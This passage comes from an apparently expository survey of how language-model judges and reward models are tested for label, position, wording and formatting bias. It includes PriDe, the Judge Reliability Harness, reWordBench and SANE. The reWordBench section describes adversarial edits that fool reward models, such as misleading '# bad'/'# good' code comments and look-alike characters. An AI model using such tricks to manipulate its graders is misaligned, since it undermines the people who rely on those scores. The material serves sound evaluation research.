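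The pattern did not hold for every model. Removing the letters reduced the bias in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, but it remained pronounced. In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, the spread on MMLU and ARC rose slightly without the letters. The team suggests that the two biases had partly cancelled each other out in these models, as described above.

Removing the letters isolates their effect less well than exchanging them, because it also changes how the model answers. GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option instead of one letter. For the open models, the team compared how probable each option's text was, adjusted for length. Some of the drop in bias may come from these changes. Removing the letters also usually lowered accuracy, and the team advises against it as a remedy.

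### How PriDe estimates a label prior

The same paper proposes a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". PriDe assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to the product of a prior for the letter, which does not depend on which option carries it, and the model's probability for the option's content, which does not depend on its letter or place.

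For a sample of questions, PriDe rotates the contents until each one has appeared under each letter once. It then averages the logarithm of the probability of each letter over these versions. Every content contributes once to every letter's average, so the content part is the same for all letters and drops out. What remains, rescaled to sum to one, is the prior:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I}\log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid I)\right),$$

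where $d_i$ is the letter, $n$ the number of options and $I$ runs over the $n$ rotations. For the remaining questions, PriDe asks only once and divides the probability of each letter by the average prior from the sample.

Suppose a judge choosing between two answers replies A with probability 0.8 in one order and 0.6 after the answers are swapped. The odds of A are 4 and 1.5, and averaging their logarithms gives prior odds of $\sqrt{4 \times 1.5} \approx 2.45$, or a prior of 71% for A. If the judge then gives A a probability of 0.65 on a new pair, the odds are 1.86. Dividing by 2.45 gives corrected odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43% for A, so the corrected verdict is B.

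PriDe needs no gold labels and few extra calls. Chujie Zheng and colleagues found that the prior was stable whether they estimated it from 2% or 20% of the questions. It also transferred reasonably well between subjects, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. GPT-3.5 did not return probabilities, so they estimated them from the answer frequencies in 100 sampled replies to each prompt.

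The "prior for the letter" that PriDe estimates also includes the effect of position. PriDe's rotations move the contents but leave the letters in their usual places, so A always comes first. In the notation used above, the logarithm of the prior odds for two answers is $p + \ell$, the sum of the position and label effects. Chujie Zheng and colleagues state that the prior includes both. For the judge in the cancellation example, PriDe would return an even prior and leave the judge's verdicts unchanged. That is a reasonable correction for the standard prompt, but it doesn't reveal that the judge has two strong biases.

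### Which bias is larger

According to *CalibraEval*, researchers had reached no consensus by 2024 on whether label or position matters more. In the most direct comparison, *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models six multiple-choice tasks and measured how often answers flipped when only the labels were reversed, when only the order was reversed, and when the contents were reversed under fixed labels (the ordinary swap). For the three stronger models, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, reversing the order changed more answers than reversing the labels in 17 of 18 cases. The 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 were more sensitive to labels in 9 of 12 cases, usually by a small margin.

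One of the tasks, Winogrande, offers just two options and so resembles pairwise judging. The results for the three Llama 2 models on this task show how much the ordinary swap can hide:

| Model | Only labels reversed | Only order reversed | Ordinary swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 89% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96% | 20% | 100% |

All three judges failed the ordinary swap on nearly every question. The smallest almost always chose by position, and the other two mostly chose by letter. None was more accurate than random guessing, so there was little real preference to counteract either bias.

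Wei and colleagues also recorded what looks like a real case of cancellation. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four endings to a passage, Llama 2 70B changed 53% of its answers when only the labels were reversed, 51% when only the order was reversed, and 28% when both were. A tester who ran only the ordinary swap, which reverses both, would have found the model about half as sensitive as it was to either change alone.

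The two studies seem to disagree about GPT-3.5. Chujie Zheng and colleagues attribute its bias mainly to the option letters, while Wei and colleagues attribute it mainly to the order. They used different releases of the model and different measures. The spread used by Chujie Zheng and colleagues measures the average lean towards a letter or position, so opposite leans offset each other, while the flip rate used by Wei and colleagues counts every changed answer. Position could therefore alter more individual answers even if letters caused more of the overall lean.

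*CalibraEval* also provides some evidence from judges themselves, by testing its correction with only one kind of consistency enforced. With ChatGPT as the judge, enforcing consistency between X0 and X1, where only position changes, helped slightly more than enforcing it between X0 and X2. With Qwen-72B, enforcing it between X0 and X2 helped slightly more. The paper interprets this as a sign that position bias dominates in some judges and token bias in others. The evidence is weak because the gaps are small and position changes along with the label between X0 and X2.

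Later studies mostly move labels and positions together, so they can only show whether the combined effect is large. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer through options A to D and found that some models avoided D, but notes that this test "cannot separate token-level and positional bias". In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on newer models. When they asked the models to reason step by step, accuracy on English questions varied across the four positions by only 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. On Chinese questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy still varied by 20.8 points.

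Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) provide the best recent evidence for pairwise judging in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the repeat flip rate, so their figures are excess flip rates. The five 2026 language models they tested as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts after an ordinary swap. Position bias and label bias are probably both small in these judges, because it would be quite a coincidence if the two nearly cancelled out in all five. The judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict, which may have helped. In the same test, eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text, all changed their verdicts.

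*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models give up a verdict, tested the effects of option letters and option order separately. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. Listing a verdict first raised its share by 2.1 percentage points in the screening runs. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely and the last by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. The little evidence that separates letter bias from order bias in recent models suggests that order bias is larger and that its direction can depend on how the question is put.

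### Relabelling the points of a scale

Pointwise judging has labels as well: the numbers that stand for the levels of quality. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether these identifiers affect the score. Their prompt contains a rubric that describes five levels in words, and it tells the judge to write feedback and then give a score from 1 to 5. In one variant the levels are called E, D, C, B and A instead, and in another i, ii, iii, iv and v. The descriptions and their order stay the same, so the answer should land on the same level each time. (The team also tested reordered rubrics.)

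Five judges scored 5,421 responses from four benchmarks. The table gives the lowest and highest flip rates across the benchmarks, where a flip is any change of level.

| Judge | Letters E to A | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18–20% | 16–23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18–26% | 18–25% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 24–27% | 17–23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24–29% | 28–52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28–37% | 31–40% |

These are raw flip rates. The team set the temperature to zero but did not measure or subtract a repeat flip rate, so some of the flips may be noise.

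A five-level score can also change more easily than a choice between two answers, because a response on the border between 3 and 4 could get either score. The changes were mostly small. When letters replaced the numbers, GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, the largest of the four benchmarks, moved by 0.21 points on average. The 18% of scores that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average, so most of those must have moved by a single level.

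Qwen3-32B has the highest rate, with 52% of its scores on the MT-Bench responses changing under Roman numerals. Yet the rank correlation between its scores and reference scores from GPT-4.1 rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.72. This can happen if most scores move in the same direction. If every response loses a point, for example, the ranking stays the same. Such a shift matters little when ranking models with one fixed prompt, but it does matter if a response must score at least 4 to pass, or if two teams compare scores collected under different labels.

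Qingquan Li and colleagues recommend letters or Roman numerals to make scores more accurate, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench was 0.567 with ordinary numbers, 0.575 with Roman numerals and 0.563 with letters. The two Qwen models agreed less well with the human scores when Roman numerals replaced ordinary numbers.

### Labels with a meaning of their own

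Swapping A and B in a pairwise prompt is a nearly neutral change, because the same two letters appear before and after and neither has to mean "better". But the labels of a scale are ordered, so a tester cannot swap 1 and 5 without telling the judge that 5 is the worst score. The tester has to replace the whole set of labels instead, and the new set may bring its own associations.

Letter grades carry meanings of their own, because models have read many texts in which an A is excellent and a C is mediocre. If the rubric describes the middle level as a solid answer with minor gaps, the label 3 barely affects how that description reads, while the label C may make the level sound worse than the rubric intends. The sequence A to E is also unusual, since American schools normally skip E and use F for a fail. If a score changes after this relabelling, the judge did not rely on the written descriptions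 alone, but the change doesn't show an arbitrary liking for a symbol, as a preference for the name "Assistant A" does.

Roman numerals are more neutral because few people use them as grades. If the meaning of letter grades were the main cause of the flips, letters should have changed more scores than Roman numerals. Letters did so in 10 of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. Mistral Small changed more scores under letters on all four benchmarks, and both Qwen models changed more under Roman numerals on all four.

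Unfamiliarity may play a part too, since a judge rarely sees a response scored "iv".

Numbers can also carry meaning. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten current models rate the toxicity and sentiment of sentences on several scales, two of which differ only in their numerals (1 to 7 and −3 to 3). After all scores were converted to the 1–7 range, toxicity ratings from the −3 to 3 scale were on average 0.31 points higher than human ratings. The probable reason is that a judge can take 0 to mean "nothing toxic here" and give it to a harmless sentence that should get −3.

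Two further results fit this explanation. Changing the scale had much less effect on sentiment, where the midpoint does mean neutral, and the toxicity error shrank when a longer prompt defined each value. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that, with the centred scale excluded, the choice of scale moved toxicity scores by only 0.07 points on average.

Relabelling is a fair test when the prompt describes every level in words, because the correct level then stays the same under any set of labels, and a change in the score is an inconsistency. If the prompt only asks for a number from −3 to 3, the judge has little besides the numerals to define the levels, so a different score may be a reasonable answer to a different question. Moving from a five-point to a ten-point scale also changes the number of levels. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies that choice and finds the closest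 agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

Pairwise labels can acquire meaning in the same way. One test by Lukassen and colleagues leaves both answers in place and replaces "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, for example GPT-5.6 for the worse answer and Llama-2-7B for the better one. Several of the typed decision models then chose the answer under the famous name. This has the same form as the step from X0 to X3, but the names also make a claim about who wrote each answer. The prompt told the judges to ignore the assistants' names, so the verdict should not have changed, and the flips count as errors. They are evidence of deference to reputation, which a test with the letters A and B could not have detected.

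## Rewording and reformatting the answer being judged

Besides swapping or renaming two answers, a tester can edit an answer's layout, wording or length and check whether the verdict stays the same. This works for pointwise judging too. Editing is harder to do well than swapping or renaming, because an edit may also change how good the answer is.

### How the Judge Reliability Harness works

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from RAND, an American research institute, that automates these tests. The user supplies the judge to test and a set of answers with expected labels. A language model writes altered versions of the answers, and a second model can check that each version deserves its intended label. A person can then accept, edit or reject each version. The judge grades the remaining versions, and the software counts how often the verdicts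 match the expected labels.

Three tests change only the layout. One adds or removes blank lines between paragraphs, one inserts clusters of extra spaces within lines, and one indents lines. The paraphrase test changes the words and sentence structure but keeps the meaning, and two length tests expand or compress the answer. The expected label stays the same in all six. Another test sends the judge unchanged answers several times.

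The inverted-answer test is directional, meaning that the judge should change its verdict. The model rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric or otherwise deserves the opposite label. For graded scales, the software can also produce new answers aimed at each level.

The expanded version in the length test may contain additional explanation, which could make it a better answer. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges across languages, avoids this problem by padding an answer with repeats of its own sentences. The padded answer is strictly worse, so a judge that prefers it must be rewarding length.

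### Four judges on four benchmarks

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since overtaken. Three of the benchmarks use written answers. PERSUADE contains argumentative essays by school students, which the judge scores from 1 to 6. The judge mostly gives yes/no verdicts on HarmBench, which covers harmful content, and FORTRESS, which covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety.

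GPT-4o-mini wrote the variants and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. The human reviewers found no variants that needed editing for these three benchmarks. The paper reports ten items per test, but most HarmBench scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that they were calculated from fifteen items.

The table shows the four judges' average agreement with the expected label. The paper numbers its layout tests but doesn't name them, so the names here follow the order in which it describes them.

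| Test | PERSUADE (1–6) | HarmBench (yes/no) | FORTRESS (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Inverted answer | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

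Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does, except on FORTRESS. The first row makes this doubtful for the essays, since judges matched the expected score on 37.5% of unchanged essays and on 42.5% after a layout change, averaged over the three tests. The evidence is stronger on HarmBench, where scores after layout changes were 6 to 18 points lower than for unchanged answers. But the largest drop in the table, 26 points, came from paraphrasing FORTRESS answers.

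These comparisons are approximate because the repeat test may have used a different sample. The paper also describes that test as comparing duplicates with each other, but its evaluation protocol scores every test against the expected label.

The paper probably attributes its most striking paraphrase result to the wrong dataset. According to the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest paraphrase score, 40%, on the PERSUADE essays. But the breakdown by test gives 50% as the lowest paraphrase score on PERSUADE and lists a score of 40% under FORTRESS.

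Gemini did make large errors on the paraphrased essays, though. Its scores were off by 1.2 levels on average over ten essays. If it matched the expected score on at least five of them, it missed the others by an average of at least 2.4 levels. (Whether a paraphrase should leave an essay's grade alone is debatable, since the grade depends partly on the wording.)

Dev and colleagues also report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the judges' scores and the expected scores on PERSUADE, but only for essays that a model wrote to fit each level. On the blank-line test, which used the students' essays, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.71.

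Averaged over all tests, the judges scored about 48% on the PERSUADE essays, 65% on HarmBench and 70% on FORTRESS. Dev and colleagues attribute the gap to PERSUADE's six-level scale. That is plausible, but exact agreement by chance is also less likely on six levels. Random guessing would score about 17%, compared with 50% on a yes/no question. A rough correction, which divides the gain over guessing by the largest possible gain, puts PERSUADE at 0.37, between HarmBench at 0.30 and FORTRESS at 0.41.

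The results on inverted answers may be more worrying for safety grading. On FORTRESS, judges gave the new correct label only half the time. Either they missed violations, or GPT-4o-mini failed to write clear ones.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, shows that the second explanation is realistic. Its items are records of an AI agent working through a task, and the software edits them to either break or satisfy the rubric. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records meant to break it, mainly because safety training limited what GPT-4o would write, but only 2 of the 16 meant to satisfy it.

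After these corrections, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 14 of the 16 violations correctly. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its reasoning, judged 11 correctly. On the 16 compliant records, Gemini judged 12 correctly and the other three judged 15 each.

### Agreement with a label is not consistency

The software compares each verdict with an expected label, and not with the judge's own verdict on the original answer. An error that the judge already made before the change therefore counts as a failure of the invariance test. Suppose a judge scores four essays before and after a paraphrase:

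| Essay | Expected score | Score for original | Score for paraphrase | Matches expected score | Same as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |

The judge scores 50% under the harness's measure, but its paraphrase consistency is 75%. Under the harness's measure, it fails on two essays whose scores stayed the same after paraphrasing and passes on the only essay whose score changed.

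Knowing the accuracy on the unchanged answers helps, but it does not settle how consistent the judge was. For yes/no verdicts with accuracy $a$ before the change and $b$ after it, the consistency $c$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$|a+b-1| \le c \le 1-|a-b|.$$

The FORTRESS averages are 83% on unchanged answers and 57.5% on paraphrases. If both tests used the same answers, consistency could be anywhere from 41% to 74%. The harness could report the exact figure if it stored the judge's verdict on each original answer and compared it with the verdict on the paraphrase.

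*RealMath-Eval* rewrote 72 student solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points, putting them in a standard format but keeping the logic the same. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points, and its exact agreement with the correct grade rose only from 0% to 2.8%. Nearly all the errors predated the rewrite and format was mostly not the problem, so a score of 2.8% on a format test would wrongly suggest extreme sensitivity to format.

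Accuracy can also hide changes in a judge's answers. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) asked judges to find the step where an AI agent went wrong, using 285 records of its work. They then had another model reword the agent's reasoning at the faulty step. Human reviewers compared 60 of the rewordings with the originals and found 56 equivalent and 4 slightly different.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
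|---|---|---|
| Correct before rewording | 174 | 167 |
| Correct after rewording | 178 | 168 |
| Answers that changed | 44 | 46 |
| Right to wrong | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong to right | 16 | 11 |

Accuracy stayed almost the same, but about 15% of GPT-4.1's answers and 16% of Claude's changed. Most of the changes between right and wrong cancelled out, and the other changes were from one wrong answer to another. Rewording the step before the error, instead of the error itself, changed 37 of GPT-4.1's answers and 46 of Claude's, so the judges were not especially sensitive to the wording of the error. Some of these changes are probably noise, but Xu and Gao don't report how often the judges' answers change when the same input is repeated.

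### How little ten items can show

The harness can produce confidence intervals, but the paper's tables do not include them. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent items, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With four matches out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 69%. With seven out of ten, it runs from 40% to 89%, so even a 30-point difference between two scores may be due to chance. A tester would need about 370 items to estimate a rate near 40% to within five points.

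Averaging over four judges does not correct for this, because all four saw the same variants. If GPT-4o-mini changed the meaning of two or three FORTRESS answers while paraphrasing them, all four judges' scores would fall. This could explain the 26-point drop on that benchmark.

Some of the paper's other findings are also about what noise would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most variable scores across the PERSUADE tests, with a standard deviation of 17 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least variable, with 11. On HarmBench the two changed places. Dev and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness depends on the task. But if a judge's true rate were 70% on every test, its scores on separate samples of ten would still have a standard deviation of about 14 points. (The tests reuse the same original answers, which should reduce this somewhat.)

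The same caution applies to the claim that Llama 4 Maverick was generally the most reliable judge and cost far less than the others. Dev and colleagues rightly call their experiments preliminary. The software is useful regardless of these results, and a team with a larger budget can run it on hundreds of items.

### reWordBench, a larger test on reward models

Developers train reward models, usually on human preferences, to rate answers during the training of other models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Seven scored each answer separately, and the other three compared the two answers directly, as in pairwise judging.

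The benchmark has 28 transformations, not all of which apply to every item. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or spaces. Others imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model ranked the better answer first, both before and after each change.

The next table gives this accuracy for three of the ten models. The starting figures vary because the transformations apply to different parts of the benchmark.

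| Transformation | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and answers | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Better answer quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 95% → 81% |
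| Answer formats exchanged in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of the better code, "# good" after each line of the worse | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

In RewardBench's mathematics items, the better solution always has its final answer in a box, and the worse one always has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats leaves the reasoning unchanged, so a model that loses 22 points after the swap must have relied partly on the box to identify the better solution.

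The code comments do not change what the program does, but they are deliberately adversarial, because the tester has to know which answer is better before adding them. The paraphrase results are more relevant to ordinary use, and there at least seven of the ten models lost between 8 and 16 points. Part of that loss may come from changes in meaning, because Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand.

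Because reWordBench compares accuracy on the same items before and after the change, errors the model was already making do not count as losses. The drop in accuracy is a lower bound on the flip rate. A fall from 91% to 75% means the model's preference reversed on at least 16% of pairs, and on more if some wrong rankings became right.

Extra spaces around punctuation lowered no model's performance by more than two points, a milder result than the harness's layout scores on HarmBench. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues altered both answers in the same way and compared only their ranking, so an equal drop in both scores would not show up. They found that some transformations changed the raw scores a lot but barely affected the ranking.

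Among the seven models that score answers separately, the one that was most accurate on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

### Training a scorer to ignore wording

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. They started from examples with a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a human score $s$, and had Llama-3-70B write a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of each answer. The training minimises

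$$\mathbb{E}\left[(RM(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde y))^2\right].$$

The first term penalises departures from the human score, and the second penalises any difference between the scores for the two versions of an answer. They set $\alpha$, the weight on the second term, to 10. If the weight is too large, the scorer could become stable but useless.

The results show some of this cost, with accuracy averaged over the transformations that apply to each category:

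| Category | Standard training: original → transformed | Paraphrase-regularised: original → transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Regularisation roughly halved the accuracy loss on transformed items in both chat categories and reduced it in the other two. But accuracy on the original items also fell by 2 to 6 points in every category, which by itself makes the loss smaller. In Chat, the loss shrank by 7.4 points, 4.3 from better results on transformed items and 3.1 from worse results on the originals. In Safety, the regularised model did worse on both, so its smaller loss does not reflect an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training data lacked safety examples.

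In the other three categories, the gain is real and extends beyond paraphrases. In Chat Hard, the loss from paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), but the average loss from the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less, reducing the Chat loss from 15.3 to 12.2 points, compared with 7.9 for the regularised model.

Wu and colleagues also used both reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from another model. An AI judge preferred the regularised model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama-3-70B, had also written the training paraphrases, so human judgments would be stronger evidence.

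### Later work on reward models

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) turn the before-and-after comparison into a significance test. For each pair of answers, they calculate the model's confidence in the better answer before and after a change, and take the difference. They randomly flip the signs of these differences many times to see how often chance would give an average drop as large as the real one. A separate measure of effect size shows whether the drop is big enough to matter. The test measures an average drop in confidence, so it could miss reversals that offset each other.

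Researchers have also begun to search for damaging paraphrases instead of sampling them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) locates the words that most affect a reward model's score, has GPT-4o reword the answers at those points, and repeats this until the reward model's preference reverses. This search can show that a harmful paraphrase exists, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary one would do harm. The rewording can also change an answer's tone. In one published example, a sympathetic reply about drinking becomes a breezy one that begins with "Wow". The paper also identifies internal features of the reward model that become unusually active on the altered answers. Suppressing these features reduced wrong preferences without retraining.

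*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) instead uses the reward model to find variants of an answer that it scores inconsistently, then trains it further on a small set of them. Robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, with no loss in scoring quality on ordinary data. This would avoid the drawback Wu and colleagues saw, although the two teams used different models and datasets.

Insensitivity to wording is useful only if the scorer still detects real errors. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that rephrasing barely changed the scores from two reward models for mathematical reasoning, but one model's scores also stayed high when the team paired a solution with an unrelated question.

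## Deciding which changes should leave a verdict alone

An invariance test works only if the correct verdict stays the same after the change, and whether it does depends on the criterion as well as the text. Extra blank lines cannot make a summary less accurate, so a judge that lowers its accuracy score because of them has made an error. They can make the summary look less professional, though, so a judge may be right to lower its score for professionalism.

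Write $V_c(x)$ for the correct verdict on a text $x$ under the criterion $c$. A transformation $t$ is meaning-preserving for that criterion if

$$V_c(t(x)) = V_c(x).$$

Whether two texts mean the same thing is a poor guide to whether they should get the same verdict. "Please resend the file" and "Send the damn file again" make the same request but deserve different scores for professionalism. Changing the year of the first Moon landing from 1969 to 1959 makes a sentence false, but its score for conciseness should stay the same.

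### Six changes under five criteria

The table shows how six common changes should affect the score for a single answer. "Depends" means the tester cannot determine the correct effect without seeing the text or a more detailed rubric. The entries assume that paraphrases and translations are accurate, added detail is true and relevant, and new variable names are random letters. For code, factual accuracy means that the program works.

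| Change | Factual accuracy | Professionalism | Concision | Coverage | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Stay: same claims | Depends: layout is part of presentation | Stay: same words | Stay: same content | Depends: paragraph breaks can show or hide the structure |
| Paraphrase | Stay: same claims | Depends: the tone may change | Depends: the length may change | Stay: same content | Depends: links between sentences may change |
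| Added detail | Stay: no new errors | Depends: only some readers need it | Fall: more words | Rise if it fills a gap, otherwise stay | Depends: it may interrupt the argument |
| Translation | Stay: same claims | Depends: politeness conventions differ | Depends: languages differ in length | Stay: same content | Stay: same order and links |
| Renamed code variables | Stay: same behaviour | Fall: harder to maintain | Depends: name length may count | Stay: same functions | Depends: readability may count |
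| Reordered sentences | Stay: same claims | Depends: disorder may look careless | Stay: same words | Stay: same content | Fall: the logical order breaks |

Some of the "stay" entries have exceptions. If a judge scores accuracy as the share of claims that are true, adding five true claims to an answer with four true claims out of five should raise its score from 80% to 90%. Reordering sentences can change a claim if "He resigned the next day" ends up after a sentence about someone else. Translating an answer into French may make it useless to a person who asked in English. Round-trip translation, into another language and back, avoids that problem, but either translation can introduce errors. Tran (2026) lists it among the meaning-preserving rewrites in *perturber*, an IBM software library of text changes.

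Whether a change should affect a verdict depends on the criterion. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, replaced meaningful variable names such as "total_sum" with random letters and asked judges whether each program was correct. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all became worse at spotting wrong programs in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. Claude's accuracy on wrong C++ programs fell from 79% to 67%. These changes in verdict were errors because the programs still did the same thing, but a judge of readability should have lowered its scores.

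### How much the definition of a criterion matters

The best evidence on which changes should matter comes from *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), in which Hu, Gao and colleagues designed 18 kinds of edit and predicted which of 11 criteria each should affect. Forty annotators then compared original and edited versions of four texts. They confirmed that reordering sentences should reduce coherence but not informativeness or faithfulness to the source.

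When each criterion came with a detailed definition, the annotators' most common answer matched the prediction for 94.4% of the combinations of edit and criterion. When the definition did little more than repeat the criterion's name, as in "whether the target is fluent", the figure fell to 76.8%. A tester who asks a judge to "rate the fluency" has therefore not settled which edits should matter, and some of the resulting flips will be hard to classify as errors. Even with detailed definitions, the annotators tended to overlook repetition when they assessed fluency, although the definition covered it.

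The judges made these distinctions much less well than people did. Reordering the sentences lowered GPT-3.5's coherence scores by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and its informativeness scores, which should have stayed the same, by 0.14. Spelling mistakes lowered coherence scores by 1.16 points, though they should not have affected them. GPT-4 was better at noticing relevant changes but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. Hu and colleagues also told the models explicitly to consider only the stated criterion, but this brought only slight and unstable improvements.

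### How SANE derives tests from a specification

The Judge Reliability Harness from Dev and colleagues, described in the previous section, applies a fixed library of rules to any judge. SANE instead has an AI agent write new rules for each judge. The agent reads the description of the criterion, the judge's implementation and output format, and some sample texts. It also receives six general requirements for any judge, including monotonicity (more of the property should not lower the score), robustness to irrelevant changes, and repeatability.

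For a toxicity judge, the agent first lists the abilities the judge needs, such as recognising toxicity without profanity. It combines this ability with monotonicity to produce what Ludwick and Hsiao call a recipe, which is a change to the text plus the expected effect on the score. In this recipe, the agent adds an insult without swear words, and the score should not fall. The agent then writes test cases from the sample texts. For example, it added a sentence to the neighbourhood-programme passage in the first section that compares a residents' association to a daycare room and suggests that its members need large-print documents with pictures.

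This recipe fits the criterion, but a judge can pass it without having the ability it targets. A judge that looks only for swear words would pass because it would give both versions the same score. To catch that judge, the recipe would have to require a higher score for the insulting version.

Ludwick and Hsiao ask three questions about each test:

- Does the rule fit the criterion ($A$)? "Layout should not matter" fits a judge of faithfulness but not a judge of professionalism.
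- Does the generated text make the requested change ($Z$)? A model asked to add an insult may write a mild criticism instead.
- Does the expected relation hold for this particular text ($I$)? Added detail should raise a coverage score, for example, but not if the passage already contained the same information.

A test is valid only if all three answers are yes. The probability of this is

$$\Pr(J) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z \mid A)\,\Pr(I \mid A, Z),$$

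and the measured factors for SANE were 0.812, 0.708 and 0.987, giving 0.568. (Multiplying the rounded factors gives 0.567.) So about 43% of the candidate tests failed somewhere.

The largest loss came from the writing, since the generated text failed to make the requested change 29% of the time even when the rule was sound. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when they asked GPT-4 Turbo to insert specific errors into answers. Sometimes it made a different change, and sometimes it explained the right change but left it out of the text. Human reviewers read every edited answer and found that some of the intended errors did not deserve a lower score. Doddapaneni and colleagues moved these to a separate set of edits that should leave the score unchanged.

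### Comparison with a fixed library

Ludwick and Hsiao ran SANE and the Judge Reliability Harness on five judges, which assessed faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 generated the tests for both systems from the same 1,200 summarisation examples, and no person edited or rejected any of the tests. GPT-5.2 then answered the three validity questions, and each decision was the majority vote of three calls.

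For each recipe that fitted its judge, they checked ten generated cases. If at least six were valid, the recipe and its cases counted as a validated test family.

| | SANE | Fixed library |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs of judge and recipe | 133 | 35 |
| Recipe fits the criterion | 108 (81.2%) | 25 (71.4%) |
| Text makes the change, if the recipe fits | 70.8% | 86.0% |
| Expected relation holds, if both are true | 98.7% | 98.6% |
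| Valid overall | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Validated test families | 77 | 21 |
| Families with all ten cases valid | 22 | 14 |
| Validated families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |

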